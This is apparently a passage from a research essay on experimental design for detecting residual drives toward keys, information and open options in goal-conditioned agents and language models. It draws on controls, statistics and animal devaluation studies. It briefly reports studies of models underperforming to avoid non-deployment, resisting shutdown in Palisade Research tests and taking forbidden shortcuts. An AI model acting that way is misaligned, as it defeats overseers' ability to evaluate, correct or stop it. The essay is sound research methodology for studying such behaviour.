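Information for sale gives more control, because its value is easy to calculate. The value is the best expected return with the information minus the best expected return without it. Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the agent may open only one. Its expected return is 0.5 without a hint and 1 with one, so the hint is worth 0.5. During training, the agent can buy a hint for 0.1, for an expected net gain of 0.4. The held-out goal specifies which box contains the prize, so the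 hint is worth nothing and buying it loses 0.1. If the hint were free, taking it would be as good as ignoring it, as with a free key.

### Open options

Keeping options open is valuable when the goal may change. Suppose a door will lock for good unless the agent gives up 1 point to prop it open. With probability p, the goal later switches to an object behind that door, worth 5 points. Propping the door open changes the expected score by 5p − 1, which is a gain whenever p is greater than 0.2. The agent receives p as part of its goal and trains mostly on values above 0.2.

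In the test, the goal is final and p is 0. Propping the door open now loses the agent 1 point, or nothing if the experimenter removes the penalty. The agent must have reason to believe that the goal is final. If goals always switched in training, keeping a second option open would be a sensible precaution, like the insurance in Gwern's example. A few training goals should therefore also be final, so that the agent learns what p = 0 means before it is tested on a new goal.

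In *Keeping doors open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) had people play "door games" and found that they spent more effort and money to keep an option when it might disappear, even if it seemed to interest them little. In a similar test of an artificial agent, the experimenter can charge the same fee for a door that would otherwise lock and, as a control, for a door that would stay open anyway. An agent that pays equally often for both is not responding to the loss of an option.

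### How the goal is stated

The form in which an agent receives its goals limits which new goals it can interpret. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) compares several forms for agents that must handle a new reward function without further training or planning.

A *reward vector* lists how much each feature of the world is worth, as in the Trip MDP. If the features are reaching the exit, picking up a key and taking a step, the goal [1, 0, −0.02] makes keys worthless and [1, −0.1, −0.02] subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each key. This makes it easy to write goals that give no reward for gathering a resource or penalize it. But the reward must be a weighted sum of the features, so every key changes it by the same amount. The goal "Collect three keys and no more" can't be written this way unless extra keys are a separate feature.

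An agent may also misjudge a task vector that it could in principle handle. Borsa and colleagues explain that a network that takes the task as an input relies on similar vectors having similar values to generalize. The best action can still change abruptly between similar vectors, as it does in the Trip MDP at 22°, and the network may put the change in the wrong place. A negative weight on keys is even further from the training tasks if all their weights were positive, although Borsa and colleagues' agents handled negative weights fairly well in a 3D game.

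A *goal image* shows the state that the agent should reach. It can show familiar objects in a new arrangement, but it cannot specify a penalty, so the experimenter has to create any penalty through the layout or by penalizing time under every goal. The image may also impose requirements that the experimenter did not intend. If it shows the key on its table, the agent cannot take the key and still match the image, and if the key is missing from the table, the agent may have to take it. Cropping the image to the target object removes this problem.

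Di Ventura and colleagues also describe an agent that receives examples of states with their rewards, which an encoder network compresses into a short code. These examples can express rewards that are not weighted sums. For instance, they could convey that a fourth key adds nothing, as long as the state records how many keys the agent holds. How well this works for a new goal depends on the reward functions used to train the encoder, which were rewards for reaching a goal, weighted sums and the outputs of random networks.

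Language can express nearly all the conditions described so far, including that the goal is final or that a key opens nothing. A small agent trained on simple commands may understand a new instruction only if it recombines words the agent already knows. A large language model understands far more, but it may act on hints that the experimenter did not mean to give. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh advise writing instructions that have one clear interpretation and do not nudge the model toward the behavior under study.

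Ambiguous instructions can make a test's results misleading. In one experiment, the model DeepSeek R1 read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 percent on an arithmetic test, and in about 60 percent of runs it scored at or below that level. This looked like self-preservation, but another sentence in the instructions could be read as a request to qualify for deployment. The researchers clarified the instructions in two different ways, and the rate fell to 6.5 percent with one and 4.2 percent with the other.

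In their prompt, Arghal and colleagues explained how keys open doors and asked the agent to take as few steps as possible. The agent needs this information to work out that a key is useless where there is no door, but the explanation also draws attention to keys. Telling the agent to leave the key alone would remove the ambiguity, but it would test obedience instead.

### New goals and changed worlds

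A test for a residual drive can change either the agent's goal or its environment. Asking only for coffee gives the agent a new goal in a familiar environment, where every action still has the same effects. Removing the door, revealing the map or adding surplus keys changes the environment but keeps the familiar goal. In both cases, the best policy does not include the resource gathering, exploration or option-keeping being tested, but an agent may adapt to one kind of change and not the other.

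The *successor representation* shows why. An agent that uses one predicts how often it will visit each future state, and multiplies these predictions by the states' rewards to decide what to do. If only the rewards change, it can combine the new rewards with its old predictions, but if the connections between states change, those predictions are out of date. After the door has been removed, an agent that has always passed the key on its way to the exit may still predict that the route goes through the key. It would then fetch the key without having any drive toward it.

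Psychologists have compared the two kinds of change in people. In the task described in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, participants learn two sequences of three images, each leading to a different reward. They then see only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the final images swapped, and choose between the two starting images. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) reports that people adapted significantly better to changed rewards than to changed connections, though they did partly adapt to the latter.

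However, adapting to a new goal is not always easier than adapting to changed connections. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a version in which new rewards also altered which choice was best later in the sequence, and people did about as badly as they did with changed connections. Stored predictions are based on the agent's existing behavior, so they become outdated when a new reward requires different behavior. Held-out goals often require the agent to abandon a route it has always taken, which makes its predictions outdated in the same way.

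These participants could learn about the change before choosing, but the agent in a residual-drive test has stopped learning, so it has to recognize the change from the goal description or from what it observes. New goals in a familiar world are better for the main test because the agent's knowledge of what its actions do is still correct. Changed worlds are a useful addition if the agent has met similar changes in training, such as houses without locked doors.

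### Useless conditions, costly conditions and a ladder of costs

By Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition, a useless key does not create a distinguishing situation, so an agent with a drive can take it with a regret of 0. A test with a useless key can still reveal drives too weak to make the agent take even the shortest detour, such as a drive of 0.03 on a grid where that detour lowers the return by 0.04.

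Penalizing resources, exploration or open options is more informative than making them useless when the aim is to show that the agent will give something up for them. But testing a single penalty shows only whether the drive is strong enough to outweigh that penalty.

A series of goals under which research loses progressively more reward avoids this problem, and changing the taste in the Trip MDP provides one. As the taste moves from an equal mixture toward coffee alone, an agent with conditional competence stops researching at about 22°. An optimal agent with a drive of 0.03 toward research would continue until about 14°. One with a drive above 0.056 would research at every taste, because research never loses more reward than that. With ε = 0.05, the test therefore cannot distinguish a drive of 0.06 from one ten times as strong.

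Higher rungs require a larger ε. When the goal is coffee alone, research reduces the reward by exactly ε, so values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would extend the ladder. But changing ε changes the world, and the agent may not notice. Giving research its own entry in the reward vector makes the penalty for research part of the goal, which the agent sees in every episode. This penalty should also vary during training so that the agent learns what the entry means.

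The ladder should begin with conditions in which the means helps the agent reach its goal. If an agent does research when tastes are equal, it still has the skill, so losing it cannot explain a later refusal. The steps should also be small, because an agent that has only seen prices between 0 and 0.1 may react unpredictably to a price of 5, and its refusal would be weak evidence of how it weighs research against coffee.

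## Other explanations for continued gathering, and the control for each

An agent that gives up reward for a key it does not need may still have no drive toward keys. It might not understand its goal, or it might be carrying the key in case a door turns out to be locked. The UK AI Security Institute similarly notes that an AI model that deletes important material may have misunderstood its instructions or received conflicting ones. Each of these explanations predicts some result that a residual drive does not, so experimenters can test them one at a time. Habit, another possible explanation, needs separate tests because most of the controls below affect habits and drives in the same way.

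### A goal the agent ignores or misunderstands

A goal-conditioned network may never learn to use its goal if the layout always reveals the task during training, because it can choose good actions from the layout alone. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports this in robot policies. A policy followed the instruction in 97 percent of trials when only the instruction identified the task, but when the layout identified it too, the policy never followed an instruction that conflicted with the layout. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene followed the instruction in 98 percent of trials in the first kind and 0 percent in the second, so an agent may use its goal in one setting and ignore it in another.

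An agent like this would fetch the key in any house that looked like the ones where it had needed a key. It would do so under every goal, as would an agent with a residual drive.

The basic control is to give the agent the same held-out goal in the same layout with the key removed. If the agent does badly there, its behavior with the key present is weak evidence of a drive. Doing well is not quite enough to show that the agent follows the goal, because it can succeed without using the goal at all. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave robot policies blank instructions, and one policy did about as well as before on a set of object-handling tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero, and policies tended to carry out the original task. An experimenter should therefore give the agent two goals in one keyless layout and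 check that it goes to a different place for each.

Success rates can also hide poor navigation. In the small mazes used in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), an agent moving at random usually reached a target before time ran out, but it took 96 steps on average, while trained agents took 4. Measuring regret or path length would show the difference.

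If the agent fails without the key, brief retraining can show whether it was close to understanding the goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) provisionally defines a model as capable of a task if it can learn to do the task well much faster than a model starting from scratch. Retraining with useless keys in view would discourage key gathering whatever its cause, so it is better to retrain the agent on the new goal in layouts without keys, then put the keys back. If the agent gathered keys because it misunderstood the goal, it should now leave them alone, whereas a drive to gather them should mostly survive. A second copy of the agent should get the same amount of practice without keys on an old goal, to show how much gathering declines simply because the agent has not seen keys for a while.

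An agent can also understand its goal but misread the map. Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct the grid from a language model's internal activity. On average, about 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. A misread map might also explain a detour to a key. The decoded maps were blurry, so decoding can support the other controls but not replace them.

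### Treating a new goal like a familiar one

Even an agent that uses its goal may treat a new goal like the training goals it most resembles. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape, then let them choose between pairs of other objects. The choices were orderly enough that one score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted which object the agents chose more often in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs.

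Agents tended to choose objects that resembled their training target. In the researchers' simplest case, training on a target with features φ gives another object, with features φ′, a value proportional to

φ′ᵀMφ

The matrix M describes how similarly the network treats the two features in each pair. Shape generally had more influence than color. These agents received no description of a goal, but a goal-conditioned network could generalize from one goal to another in the same way.

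Suppose the training goals put every cup behind a locked door and every ball in the hall, and the held-out goal is a green cup in the hall. A network that treats all cups alike will fetch the key for the green cup but not for a green ball, while an agent with a residual drive should fetch the key for both. If the agent takes the key and then walks to the door that cups were behind in training, it is probably pursuing an old goal.

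An agent may keep gathering keys because a held-out goal resembles the goals that required keys in training. Experimenters can test this by using held-out goals that resemble those training goals to different degrees. If similarity explains the gathering, the agent should gather less as the goals become less similar. Experimenters can also prevent this problem by putting half the cups and half the balls behind doors in training, so that the type of object does not predict whether the agent needs a key.

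### Sensible hedging

As in Gwern's insurance example, an agent that is unsure of its goal or the rules may have good reason to gather resources. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give the example of a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can follow a hand-drawn map, or it can look through the windows of each enclosure, a method that works 95 percent of the time. The map is always right, so a robot that can read it does best to go straight to the otters, but one that expects to misread more than 5 percent of new maps does better by looking through the windows.

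Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy under such uncertainty may include actions that are suboptimal in *every* environment the agent considers possible. An agent can therefore have positive regret, measured against the true rules, and still act sensibly given what it knows.

The reasoning about propping a door open also applies to keys. Suppose the agent loses 2 points if it fetches a key now and L = 10 points if it has to come back for it later, and it thinks it will need the key with probability q. Fetching the key now as a precaution is worthwhile if q is above 0.2.

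The control is to tell the agent, in a form it learned to interpret during training, that no door on its route is locked. But the agent may not fully accept the statement. If it still acts as though q were 0.1, it will give up as much as 0.1 × 10 = 1 point for the key. So will an agent that fully accepts the statement but has a drive of d = 1.

The experimenter can tell the doubtful agent from the agent with the drive by changing L, the number of points lost by coming back for the key. If L is raised to 20, the doubtful agent should give up as many as 2 points for the key, while the agent with the drive should still give up only 1. This works only if the agent has learned to take account of L, which the experimenter can check with goals where a door may really be locked.

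### Free gathering, random actions and exploration bonuses

An agent may take unneeded keys without any drive to gather them. If taking them never lowered its reward in training, it never learned to avoid them. Such an agent should stop when taking a key carries even a small penalty, provided it has learned to respond to penalties of that kind. Comparison with the computed optimum shows whether taking a key lowered the agent's reward.

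Some pickups are accidents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured this by placing an invisible object in their mazes, and agents stepped on it about 20 percent of the time on their way to a visible target. In a maze that small, a pickup rate at that level may reflect only the layout. Shah and colleagues provide another baseline, an agent moving at random in a grid world where shields protect against monsters. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on long episodes collected shields at about the same rate as the random agent.

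Random action choice also causes accidental pickups. Many training methods reward some randomness so that the agent keeps trying new actions, and experimenters often leave it on during the test. For example, Arghal and colleagues sampled their language model's answers at a temperature of 0.7, which preserves some variation. The control is deterministic action choice, in which the agent always takes its most probable action. If the pickups were random, most should disappear.

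Deterministic choice turns a 60 percent preference for the key's path into 100 percent and a 40 percent preference into 0, so the results are a poor measure of a drive's strength. It can also make an agent worse at its task. Ghosh and colleagues trained a network to guess the label of an image, with repeated attempts allowed. Because its choices were deterministic, it made the same wrong guess over and over. An agent in a maze might similarly walk into one wall until time runs out. Experimenters should run the test both with and without random choice.

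Continued gathering could also come from an exploration bonus, a reward that some training methods add for encountering anything new or hard to predict. *Satisfied, Not Solving (2026)* describes an experiment in which Burda and colleagues gave a curious agent a "noisy TV" and an action that changed the channel. The TV was irrelevant to the task but kept showing something new, and it drastically slowed learning. An agent trained this way might keep seeking novelty after the bonus ends. That would be a real drive, but one produced by the reward for novelty rather than by the usefulness of information. The control is to train other agents without the bonus.

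### Attraction to conspicuous objects

A key may attract an agent because it stands out. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) describes a maze game that showed the keys an agent had already collected in a corner of the screen. The agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these pictures, which it could not collect.

A network may respond to different visual features than a person would expect. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents to find a yellow line, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. Most chose the gem, which looked like a preference for color over shape. The researchers traced much of this to the agents using only one of the image's red, green and blue channels to find the target. They also found that in the original version of the maze, shrinking the image to the agent's resolution made lines invisible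 about half the time but gems only about 20 percent of the time. A neutral object must therefore match the key in the image the agent receives.

If a neutral object looks too much like the key, Brown and Young's results suggest that some of the key's learned value would carry over to it. Subtracting its pickup rate would then remove part of the drive from the measurement. Swapping the objects' roles between training runs avoids this problem. In half the runs, crosses open doors and rings do nothing, and in the other half the roles are reversed. Agents from both halves will prefer the cross if it is simply more conspicuous, but if past usefulness matters, each agent will prefer the object that used to open doors.

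It also helps to train agents in the same houses with the doors already open, so that keys appear but never help. These agents have the same network design, objects and amount of training as the other agents, and differ only in whether keys were useful. However, they may have learned to avoid keys if fetching one wasted time, which would make the other agents look more attracted to keys than they are.

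Testing both groups with a neutral object is a partial check. Suppose the main agents take the key in 30 percent of episodes and the neutral object in 12 percent, while the comparison agents take each in 10 percent. The comparison agents would then show no sign of avoiding keys in particular, and the usefulness of keys in training would account for a difference of about 18 percentage points.

### A use the designer missed

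Picking up a key might clear a square that the agent needs to cross, or delay an enemy. It could also help an agent without memory avoid repeating a search, because an empty table shows that it has already searched that corridor.

Computing the optimum can show that taking a key helps by clearing a square or delaying an enemy, as long as the calculation uses the actual simulator and not the designer's simplified account of the rules. It can't show that a key is useful as a reminder, because a program that knows the whole map does not need one. To find such uses, an experimenter can train new networks of the same design on the held-out goal alone. If they also learn to take keys that carry a penalty, keys probably have a hidden use. If they leave the keys and do at least as well as the original agent, a hidden use is unlikely.

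### Associations learned from text

Language models are trained on many stories, game guides and programs in which people find keys and open doors. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this may explain why their model moved toward useless keys. Their prompt could also explain it. Under the label "Important", it told the model to pick up the key before trying to open the door, and its sample grid contained both a key and a door.

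Changing the objects' names can test whether the model gathers an object because of associations with its name. The experimenter calls the useful object a "pebble" and the useless one a "key", while keeping the rules the same. If the model gathers the useless object only when it is called a "key", it is responding to the word. The prompt's influence needs a separate control, such as a version that leaves out the explanation of doors and uses a sample grid without a key.

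Examples in a prompt can strongly affect a model's behavior without any further training. Shah and colleagues showed the language model Gopher ten worked problems, each with two unknown values that the model had to request. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it responded, "What's 6?" The model may have been copying the pattern of the examples rather than showing a drive to gather information. Adding a few problems with no unknowns to the examples would test this.

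Earlier parts of a conversation can have a similar influence. *Inherited Goal Drift (2026)* reports an experiment in which language-model agents pursued lower emissions for 16 or 32 steps before their goal changed to maximizing profit. Most of the models had trouble keeping to the active goal. A test of useless resources should therefore start each held-out goal in a new conversation, so the model does not see its own earlier gathering.

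Gerson and Aditya describe another case of unclear instructions, in which several models resisted shutdown in tests by Palisade Research but stopped resisting when told clearly that shutdown took priority over the task.

Researchers cannot easily train a comparison model that has never read about keys. The closest substitute is the same model before reinforcement learning on the goals being studied. If the earlier version gathers just as many useless keys, the reinforcement learning did not create the tendency.

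### The pattern each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause of the gathering. In practice, several may act at once.

| Explanation | Same goal with the key absent | Neutral object in the key's place | Rising cost of the key | Most informative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ignored or misunderstood | Poor performance, or the same behavior under different goals | Leaves it | Little effect if the agent thinks it needs the key | Gathering stops after brief retraining without keys |
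| New goal treated like a familiar one | May go to the old target | Leaves it | Stops when the key would no longer pay under the old goal | Gathering fades as goals become less similar to those that needed keys |
| Sensible hedging | Good performance | Leaves it | Stops at the key's expected benefit | Gathering rises with the loss the key might prevent |
| Free gathering | Good performance | May take it | Stops at a small cost | Computed optimum shows that the pickups were free |
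| Random actions | Some needless detours | Takes it equally often | Falls gradually | Gathering mostly stops under deterministic choice |
| Exploration bonus | May wander toward new things | Takes it if it is novel | May continue | Agents trained without the bonus do not gather |
| Conspicuous object | Good performance | Takes it if it is equally conspicuous | May continue | Agents that never needed keys gather them too |
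| Hidden use | Best possible return may be lower | Leaves it unless it has the same use | Stops at the hidden benefit | New agents trained only on this goal also gather |
| Association from text | Good performance | Takes it if its name is "key" | May continue | Gathering follows the name, not the function |
| Residual drive | Good performance | Leaves it, or takes it less often | Stops at a similar cost under many goals | Only agents for which keys were useful gather them, and they continue under the other controls |

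### Why training runs are the unit of evidence

An experimenter who trains 10 agents and tests each for 100 episodes has 1,000 episodes but only 10 independent agents. All the episodes from one agent come from the same network, so they show what that network does. Whether the training method tends to produce a drive depends on what other training runs would produce.

Training runs can differ a great deal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line and others the gem, and most still navigated well. In another experiment, only one of 512 agents was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

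Suppose 4 out of 10 agents take a useless key in 90 percent of episodes and the other 6 take it in 10 percent. The average is 42 percent. Treating the 1,000 episodes as independent would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 39 to 45 percent. The correct calculation uses one pickup rate per run:

standard error = s/√R

Here R is the number of runs and s is the standard deviation of their rates. With s = 0.41 and R = 10, the standard error is 0.13. The interval runs from about 12 to 72 percent, and the 1,000 episodes give about as much information as 14 independent ones. Training more agents would narrow the interval, but testing each agent for 10,000 episodes would hardly change it.

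The average also hides the most important fact about these agents, that they fall into two groups, so a report should give the rate for every run. To compare the key with a neutral object, the experimenter can subtract one rate from the other within each run and analyze the 10 differences. If there were no real preference, all 10 would have the same sign only about once in 500 experiments. With 5 runs, they would all have the same sign about once in 16 experiments, so such a result is weak evidence even if each run includes thousands of episodes.

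An experimenter could see no drive in 10 runs even if one forms occasionally. If 25 percent of runs produced a drive, there would still be a 6 percent chance of seeing none in 10. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a drive that forms once in 500 runs, an experimenter would need about 1,500 runs.

Few researchers can train a large language model even twice, so their conclusions usually apply to particular models. Samples from the same task are also not independent, because one task may be unusually tempting. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that two Gemini models took shortcuts 14.8 percentage points more often than eight other models. If all 1,680 samples were independent, the 95 percent interval would be roughly 11 to 19 points. When the researchers repeatedly resampled both the tasks and the models, the interval widened to 3.4 to 28.4 points.

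### How a test can miss a drive

An agent with a weak drive may refuse even the shortest detour to a useless key. Making the key slightly useful can reveal the drive. Suppose the shortest detour lowers the expected return by 0.04 and the key raises it by 0.02. Taking the key then lowers the expected return by only 0.02 overall, so an optimal agent with a drive of 0.03 would take it. The agent must be accurate enough to respond to such small differences, which the experimenter can test with other rewards of the same size.

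Deterministic choice can also hide a weak drive. If the drive is 0.10 and the cost is 0.12, an agent that always picks the option it values more never takes the key. If the same agent chooses partly at random, it will take the key more often than an equally random agent with no drive.

Explicit instructions can suppress gathering without removing the tendency behind it. In a follow-up by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the two Gemini models took a forbidden shortcut in 13 of 18 trials when the official route was blocked, but in only 4 of 18 when a reminder of the policy was added. The shortcut was useful, so taking it is not evidence of a residual drive, but the drop shows how much a reminder can change a model's behavior. Experimenters should therefore include a version that states the goal clearly without saying whether to take the key.

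A negative result is most useful as an upper limit on the strength of a drive. If agents reliably fetch keys they need, respond correctly to penalties of 0.02, and leave useless keys alone under many goals when taking them carries that penalty, then any drive they have in those conditions is probably weaker than 0.02.

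## Telling a drive from a habit

Controls for misread goals, hedging and accidents usually don't distinguish a drive toward keys from a habit of fetching them. Psychologists faced a similar problem with rats that press levers for food, and their solution is the starting point for testing artificial agents.

### Making the outcome worthless

A rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or because the lever has come to trigger pressing. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and a control group an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental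 Chain*, explain that the aversion came from an injection that made the rats ill. Finally, both groups could press the lever, but no food came.

Rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than rats with an aversion to another food. The two aversions were about equally strong in a later test, so a general effect of illness cannot explain the difference. The rats must have connected pressing with the particular food it produced.

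Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*. The test must withhold the food, because a rat that received the unpleasant food after pressing could learn to stop from that experience alone. *Stimulus control of habits* describes an experiment in which rats with an aversion to the food pressed as often as other rats while no food came. They pressed less than the others once pressing delivered food again, so a test with food would have hidden their habit.

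Long training can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reports that after about 360 rewarded lever presses, rats can keep pressing for food they would now reject. But when food was available only during a short tone, pressing could stay goal-directed even after about 1,054 rewarded presses. In these experiments, it became a habit if every tone brought food, but not if only half of them did. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to an action when its reward is predictable. If trained networks behave similarly, an agent that needed a key in every training house would be especially likely to form a habit of collecting keys.

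Behavior does not always become steadily more habitual with training. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found that rats responded to devaluation in the middle of their training but not early or late in it. Some actions within a task can also be more habitual than others. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, mice with long training kept pressing a lever for devalued food, but how much they licked and checked for food still depended on its value. An agent might likewise fetch keys out of habit but explore only when exploring helps, so experimenters need to test each behavior separately.

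### Failed attempts to produce habits in people

Overtraining produces habits much less reliably in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments, with 43 to 74 participants each, in which longer training did not produce stronger habits. In one, participants pressed a foot pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist, practicing either 2 or 33 times with each signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told participants that no more shocks would come there. Participants with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the unnecessary pedal. The other experiments used loud noise, points or snacks, with up to three days of training. Two of them repeated the only published experiment that had found an effect of overtraining in people.

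Perhaps the training was too short. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit. People may also form habits but override them when they have time to think. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a later success with a phone game that people played in daily life. Longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation, although the most engaged players tended to remain goal-directed.

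A participant who keeps responding may also still want the outcome. In several earlier experiments, participants ate one snack until they were full, but they could still have wanted to earn more of it for later. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) used money instead and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. Among 107 participants, three days of training produced no more habitual responding than one day, and most adjusted to the change. Those who did not adjust were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

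A test of an artificial agent therefore needs a separate check, for every training run, that the devaluation worked. For example, the experimenter can offer the agent a direct choice between the devalued outcome and one that still has value. If the agent still chooses the devalued outcome, it may be gathering keys to serve a goal it still has.

### A version for artificial agents

An experimenter can devalue either the object behind the locked door or the key. If the object becomes worthless, an agent with conditional competence should stop fetching the key. An agent with a habit will continue, and so will one with a drive, because the key itself has not been devalued.

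A held-out goal that subtracts some amount from the return for each key can help distinguish a drive from a habit. An agent with a drive of 0.16 should stop taking keys once the penalty exceeds 0.16, while a purely habitual agent should continue at any penalty. However, an agent with a very strong drive might also keep taking keys at every penalty tested if the range is limited, and so might an agent that doesn't understand penalties on keys. The experimenter can test the agent's understanding by putting similar penalties on other objects.

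To test an agent without feedback, the experimenter should withhold its rewards as well as stop updates to the network. Stopping updates prevents ordinary learning, but a network with memory may still adapt within an episode if it can observe its rewards.

Schulz and Scheuber have designed, but not yet run, a devaluation experiment for machines to learn about compulsive behavior in people. In an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes more often than healthy participants did, even after being told that the outcomes were worthless. The patients also knew less about which response earned which outcome. They may have had weak goal-directed control or overly strong habits.

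In the machine version, an agent earns rewards by responding to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenter then makes an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent it is now worthless, and tests both copies without feedback. Schulz and Scheuber propose three comparisons to find out why an agent keeps responding. The table below lists their predictions for weak control and excess habit, with a row added for a residual drive.

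| Explanation | Brief and long training | Knowledge of which response earns what | After silencing the pathway from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Continues after both | Impaired | Still continues |
| Excess habit | Continues only after long training | Intact | Stops |
| Residual drive toward the resource | Either pattern is possible | Intact | Still continues, if the agent can get the resource another way |

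An agent that knows what its actions produce and keeps gathering after silencing would be a good candidate for a drive. Silencing has a precedent in animals. Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023) report in *Navigation through the complex world* that when experimenters disrupt a rat's dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, the rat's actions remain sensitive to devaluation.

A comparable pathway is hard to find in a network. Schulz and Scheuber note that current networks rarely have components that researchers can separate in this way, and silencing a mixture of components could damage planning as well as habit.

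Language models raise a further problem because their training text describes habits, and they could reproduce the expected pattern from it. Schulz and Scheuber suggest giving a description of the training to a copy of the model that has not had the training being tested. If that copy behaves the same way as the trained one, the experiment cannot distinguish an effect of training from an effect of reading. Researchers must first check on another task that the copy can use such a description.

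### Stored values and planning

An agent's response to devaluation depends on what it has stored. Many agents store *action values*. The value Q(s,a) is the return the agent expects after taking action a in state s. *Predictive representations* gives the standard rule for learning it:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′,a′) is the value of the best action in that state. The learning rate η sets how far each experience moves the estimate.

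*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a simulated agent that must press a lever and then go to a food tray to get a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, going to the tray after pressing is worth 1, so pressing is worth 0.9. The experimenter then poisons the food, which changes its reward to −1.

Suppose an agent with stored action values learns this only at the tray. Its value for going to the tray falls to −1, but its value for pressing the lever stays at 0.9 because it has not pressed the lever since the change. In a test without learning, it presses the lever and then leaves the food alone. With learning on, η = 0.1, and an alternative worth 0 after the press, the first press would lower the value of pressing only to 0.81.

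Balleine and colleagues found a similar pattern in rats that had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. After the sugar water was paired once with illness, the rats performed the second action less but the first as often as before. The first action was not simply a habit, because in another experiment, letting rats taste the sugar water again reduced that action too, without any chance to practice it. Before this tasting, many of the rats had apparently not learned how unpleasant the sugar water had become.

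Fetching a key is also an early step in a sequence, so an agent that fetches the key and then ignores the locked door may have an outdated value for that step rather than a drive toward keys.

Other agents store *state values*, where V(s) is the return the agent expects from state s onward. If holding a key was usually followed by a reward, the state of holding one has a high value. An agent that can predict where its next step leads may keep moving toward that state after the reward behind the door is gone.

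Something similar may happen in animals. Some rats approach a lever that signals food, even though touching it does nothing. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* cites earlier reports that these rats keep approaching the lever when the food is devalued. The signal itself seems to have become attractive to them.

An agent that plans works out the consequences of its actions when it chooses. If it knows that pressing leads to food and that the food is now worth −1, it stops pressing at once, unless it also values something else along the way.

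In a goal-conditioned agent, stored values also depend on the goal, written Q(s,a,g) and V(s,g). A new goal can change them without further learning if the network generalizes well, but if it generalizes badly, the key may keep a high value from goals that needed it. We can't tell from the training method which case applies. Researchers have even found a network that learned to search through possible future moves without a built-in planner.

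### The new-route test

A habit and a drive are easiest to tell apart when the agent can no longer get the key in the familiar way but knows a new way to get it.

Suppose an agent has always picked up keys from a table. In a separate stage of training, it learns that pressing a button releases whatever is in a glass case. The case holds balls and cups but never a key, so training never rewards the agent for getting a key this way. In the test, the table is empty, a key is in the case, and the agent has a held-out goal for which keys are useless. An agent with a drive toward keys should press the button, while an agent with a habit should walk to the empty table or go straight to its goal.

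Each result needs a comparison:

- *A goal that needs the key.* If the agent doesn't press the button here either, it has not worked out that the button can provide a key, and its refusal under the held-out goal means little.
- *An empty case.* If the agent presses anyway, pressing the button has itself become a habit.
- *A neutral object in the case.* If the agent releases this as often as the key, it may simply like to open the case.
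- *A cost for pressing.* Raising this cost gives a break-even point, which should be close to the break-even cost for fetching a key from the table if the same drive is behind both.

Placing the key in an unfamiliar corner is an easier version, but a reflex to approach any visible key would also lead the agent there. To rule this out, the experimenter can put the key behind a glass wall so that the agent must first walk away from the key to reach it. An agent with only the reflex would stay pressed against the glass. Some agents cannot manage the detour, so this version also needs a goal that requires the key, to check whether the agent can reach it.

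Results from rats suggest that moving the whole test to a new setting would help tell a drive from a habit. Bouton reports that rats' habits weaken when they face the same lever in a different chamber, and that goal-directed actions depend less on the setting. If agents are similar, an agent that still gathers keys after both the route and the surroundings change is unlikely to be doing so out of habit.

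Passing the new-route test does not show that an agent wants the key for its own sake. An agent that has learned a high value for holding the key will try to get it by any route it understands, including the button, but it may do so only because it still expects a reward to follow.

| What guides the agent | Old route, key now useless | New route, key now useless |
|---|---|---|
| Stored action values from training | Takes the key | Leaves it, unless the values generalize to the new action |
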